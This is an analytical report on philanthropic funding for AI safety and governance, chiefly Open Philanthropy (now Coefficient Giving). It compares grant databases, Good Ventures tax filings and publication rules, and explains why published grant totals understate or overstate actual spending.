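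Open Philanthropy and the Packard Foundation have both funded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The dialogues bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI risks. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the forum for its work on AI policy, worth $1,167,513 in total, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*. The Packard Foundation gave it $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Open Philanthropy's total is 2.6 times Packard's $450,000. The two cannot be compared by year because the description of Open Philanthropy's grants does not give their length.

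The two foundations also categorize their grants to the forum differently. Open Philanthropy put its grants under AI risk. Packard put its first grant under "Special Initiatives" and its second under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so a search of Packard's funding areas for AI would miss both. The narrow count of Open Philanthropy's governance grants also excludes those to the forum, and including them would raise the total from $149.9 million to $151.1 million.

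Open Philanthropy gave 72% of the $1.6 million from these two funders. Longterm Wiki also lists a 2024 grant of $580,000 to the forum, without showing the funder. If the money came from someone else, Open Philanthropy's share falls to 53%, but the entry could also duplicate one of Open Philanthropy's two grants.

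## Why published grants and actual spending differ

The same grant can have different figures in the funder's approvals, the payer's tax return and the public database. Some differences are only due to timing, but others arise because some of the money is never listed in the database.

### From recommendation to payment

A staff member called the grant investigator looks into a possible recipient and asks senior staff for approval. If they agree, Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, recommends the grant to a separate body. That body makes its own legal checks and pays. Coefficient Giving gives four examples of such bodies:

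- Coefficient Giving Advisors, its own grantmaking entity
- Good Ventures Foundation
- Silicon Valley Community Foundation
- National Philanthropic Trust

Grants have also come from at least one other fund, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Kindora's commercial profile of the fund lists grants to housing campaigns and $3 million for a ballot initiative. The fund also paid one of Horizon's grants.

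Over 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved were funded, and in most of the other cases the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. The median wait for payment in 2024 was 22 days for American non-profits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. A grant to Oxford approved in December would therefore probably be paid the following year.

The entries on Open Philanthropy's old site don't list the payer, so anyone who wants to confirm a payment has to guess whose tax filing to check.

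### What the tax filings can confirm

The most useful filing is Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, the annual return that American private foundations file. The return for July 2022 to June 2023 lists each grant's recipient and amount, with a brief description of its purpose. It also separates payments from money the foundation still owed. For example, the Center for a New American Security received $1.5 million for AI policy and governance that year and was still owed another $3.3 million.

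Across all causes, the foundation recorded $369.4 million in grants on its books, 15% more than the $320.9 million it paid out. Nearly all of the difference comes from a $46.9 million rise in what it owed grantees.

The amount paid in a year can also differ from the annualised amount. None of CSET's three grants was made in the twelve months covered by the return. Spreading the earlier grants evenly over their terms gives about $24 million for that period, but the return lists a payment of $17.9 million.

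The return is much less help in deciding what counts as governance, because it doesn't list focus areas. It lists four payments to RAND, totalling $26.7 million, with only "general support" as the purpose. If all of that was for AI policy, RAND's total would rise from $8.5 million to $35.2 million, second only to CSET. But RAND works on many subjects, and the return doesn't show how much of the money was for AI policy.

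Searching by recipient can also miss grants that are listed under another organization. A payment of $769,680 for Longview Philanthropy's AI policy work appears under Effective Ventures Foundation USA, and $1.96 million for Epoch AI's work appears under Rethink Priorities. The yearly table of governance grants uses fiscal years, so it puts Horizon's $11.8 million in 2023 even though the foundation could have paid it in the second half of 2022.

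Filings by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust are weaker evidence, because both manage donor-advised funds and don't have to name the donor. A filing by Coefficient Giving Advisors should at least link a payment to Open Philanthropy, though not necessarily to AI governance.

The filings also come late. The newest return on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024, so it can't be used to confirm any of the growth in 2025 and 2026. It lists $377 million in charitable disbursements for all causes. Coefficient Giving's total for calendar 2024 was probably around $650 million, since it reports that its giving grew by over 50% in 2025 to more than $1 billion. Although the two periods only partly overlap, organizations other than Good Ventures probably paid a large share of that total.

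### How the publication rules have changed

The table compares the 2024 rules in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* with Coefficient Giving's current rules. Open Philanthropy added the sentence on contracts between May and November 2024.

| Subject | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grants published | "Almost all" | "The vast majority" |
| Reasons to withhold a grant | Safety, impact or privacy | Safety, privacy or a significant loss of effectiveness, especially in sensitive political or legal settings |
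| Delay | Possible, because of a backlog or the grantee's wishes | Typically up to a few months, sometimes until the grantee's own announcement |
| Similar grants | Sometimes share a page | Sometimes share an entry |
| Contracts | Sometimes published, if "grant-like" | Sometimes published, especially if "grant-like" |
| Written summaries | For most grants | Ended in mid-2025 for most grants |

The reasons for withholding a grant have hardly changed. Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says only that "many grants" will appear in the public databases, but this is probably just cautious legal wording.

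The end of the summaries matters more because it lowers any count of governance grants, though not the AI fund's total. Even a descriptive title may not contain the words "policy" or "governance". For example, an $8.3 million grant to the Center for a New American Security in June 2025 is titled "AI Security and Stability Program".

### Which way each difference moves the total

**Withheld grants** permanently lower the public total. "Almost all" and "the vast majority" refer to the number of grants published, so a few large withheld grants could still add up to a lot of money.

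Coefficient Giving probably withholds more governance grants than technical ones under its exception for political work. This is an inference, because it doesn't publish the number or subjects of the grants it withholds. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave the example of grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use grant details to prepare against them. That example fits a campaign for AI legislation much better than it fits a university project on benchmarks.

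The most political grants may be the hardest to find in tax records. Coefficient Giving can support projects that involve lobbying, but Good Ventures Foundation reported that it made no attempt to influence legislation in the year to June 2023, so other organizations presumably pay for the lobbying.

However, the database lists advocacy grants, including those to the Center for Responsible Innovation and Global Shield, so Open Philanthropy doesn't omit grants just because they fund political work. The safety and privacy exceptions could also leave some technical grants out of the database.

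**Late publication** temporarily lowers the total. Some of the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 may still have been missing from the lists in November. The funder can also change a grant's amount later. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces an entry for a January 2025 grant of £845,790, whose amount Open Philanthropy updated that May.

**Grouped entries** lower the number of grants but don't change the dollar total, as long as each entry gives the combined amount. Grouping may be common. Longterm Wiki lists about 2,600 grants by the organisation, while the organisation reports more than 6,000. Some of the missing grants will be newer or unpublished, but many are probably small awards to individuals. The foundation's return for 2022–23 lists more than 100 such awards, including eleven technology policy fellowships worth a total of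 $927,000.

**Contracts** that the funder leaves out make the published total lower than actual spending. Good Ventures Foundation paid Rethink Priorities $690,000 for "project consulting" in 2022–23, separately from its grants. The foundation's tax return doesn't link this work to AI, so the payment shows only that contracts can be large enough to matter.

Regranting, in which a grantee passes money on to others, can make a governance total too low if the count leaves out governance work funded this way, or too high if it adds the grantee's grants to Open Philanthropy's and counts some money twice. Open Philanthropy gave about $10.8 million in 2022–23 to support two funds that make their own grants, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The database may not list the final recipients of regranted money. For example, Open Philanthropy managed a fund for work on lead poisoning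 but treated it as a grantee and listed the fund's grants on the fund's own website instead.

**Commitments recorded before payment** make the published total higher than actual spending in the year of the award and lower in later years. When giving is growing fast, this makes spending look higher than it is. In 2026, Coefficient Giving committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and much of that will presumably be paid after the year ends.

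For past years, withheld and unidentified grants probably have the largest effect, so the public record likely understates governance spending. For 2026, unpaid commitments could well outweigh the missing grants, so the published total may exceed what grantees have received.

### How large the gap is

An outside count in the summer of 2026 found 226 grants for 2025 on the public lists of the AI fund and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. But Berger's letter for Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 technical grants. If the lists were complete, that would leave at most 25 for governance and capacity building together. That is too few, because Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has at least seven such grants from June 2025 alone, including grants to GovAI and BlueDot Impact.

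At that rate there would be 84 in a year, and the public lists would be missing about 60 grants, or a fifth of the total. One month is a small sample, and grouped entries may account for much of the difference, in which case little money is missing. Late publication probably explains only a small part of the difference, because the public total for 2025 rose from about $400 million in the summer to $409 million in November.

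Late publication matters much more while a year is still under way. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), Thomas Barnes counted $28 million in technical grants for 2024 as of October. The total that Coefficient Giving later reported for the year was $46 million, or $18 million more. Three effects are mixed together in that gap:

- **The unfinished year.** Barnes projected part of his count to the end of the year by adding about a fifth. Doing the same for the whole count gives $33.6 million, which accounts for $5.6 million of the gap.
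- **Definition.** Barnes took the grants under the AI focus area, removed policy grants and sorted the rest mostly by title. This left in forecasting and field-building, so his definition was probably broader than the technical team's. For 2022 he found $62.1 million even without evaluations of AI systems, while Cotra's estimate for the team was about $25 million. The definition should therefore have made his 2024 count too high, although he would have missed technical grants under other focus areas.
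- **Late publication.** Open Philanthropy had approved some grants that were not yet on its website. These, along with withheld grants and any rush of awards at the end of the year, have to explain the remaining $12.4 million, or 27% of the year's total. If Barnes's definition was indeed too broad, they have to explain even more.

The missing grants also made a decline in funding look steeper than it was. Barnes projected that technical funding other than evaluations would be 83% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Berger later reported that about $25 million of the $46 million went to benchmarks, which leaves about $21 million for everything else. That is 66% below Barnes's figure for 2022, and the fall would probably be smaller still on his broader definition.

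Coefficient Giving raised the grant count on its AI fund's page from "480+" in spring 2026 to "570+" by 24 November, so a copy of the database made in the spring would lack about one in six of the grants counted in November. The increase of roughly 90 doesn't measure the gap between published grants and actual spending, because it may include both new awards and late entries for older ones.

Still, the increase looks slow, at about 11 to 15 grants a month, whereas technical grants alone averaged about 17 a month in 2025. Bigger grants could be the reason, since Coefficient Giving made most of its largest grants for AI and other catastrophic risks in 2026. A backlog of unpublished grants would also make the increase look slow.

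### Copies that go out of date

Copies of the funder's data can be out of date. The EA Grants Database, a website that combines several funders' grant lists, launched in February 2026 with no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, although the funder's own pages already listed newer ones. The move from one central database to a separate one for each fund may have caused the gap, which the website's creator soon fixed.

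Good Ventures' database was also behind. In a copy from November 2025, the newest of its 2,289 grants were from June. Using it to fill the gaps in Open Philanthropy's list by adding the two together would double-count the grants Open Philanthropy recommended, which Good Ventures says appear in both.

But the copy does contain three governance grants from June 2025 that are missing from the narrow count of $149.9 million:

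- Center for a New American Security, $8,324,325
- GovAI, general support, $2,800,000
- International Conference on Machine Learning, for a workshop on AI governance, $12,545

Adding them raises the narrow count for 2025 from $16.1 million to $27.2 million. Also adding the $4.8 million listed on the tax return for the Center for a New American Security's earlier grant brings the narrow count for all years to about $166 million.

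Jacco Rubens misjudged both the size and the direction of funding because his data were incomplete. For *Historical EA funding data* (2025), he combined the grant lists of Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism. He estimated how complete each list was for 2025 and scaled it up to a full year. The resulting totals appeared to show a steady decline in funding since 2022.

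A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. Rubens raised the 2024 and 2025 figures to allow for unpublished grants and added data from other funders. He concluded that the new data contradicted the decline, but warned that the revised figures were no longer comparable with those for earlier years.
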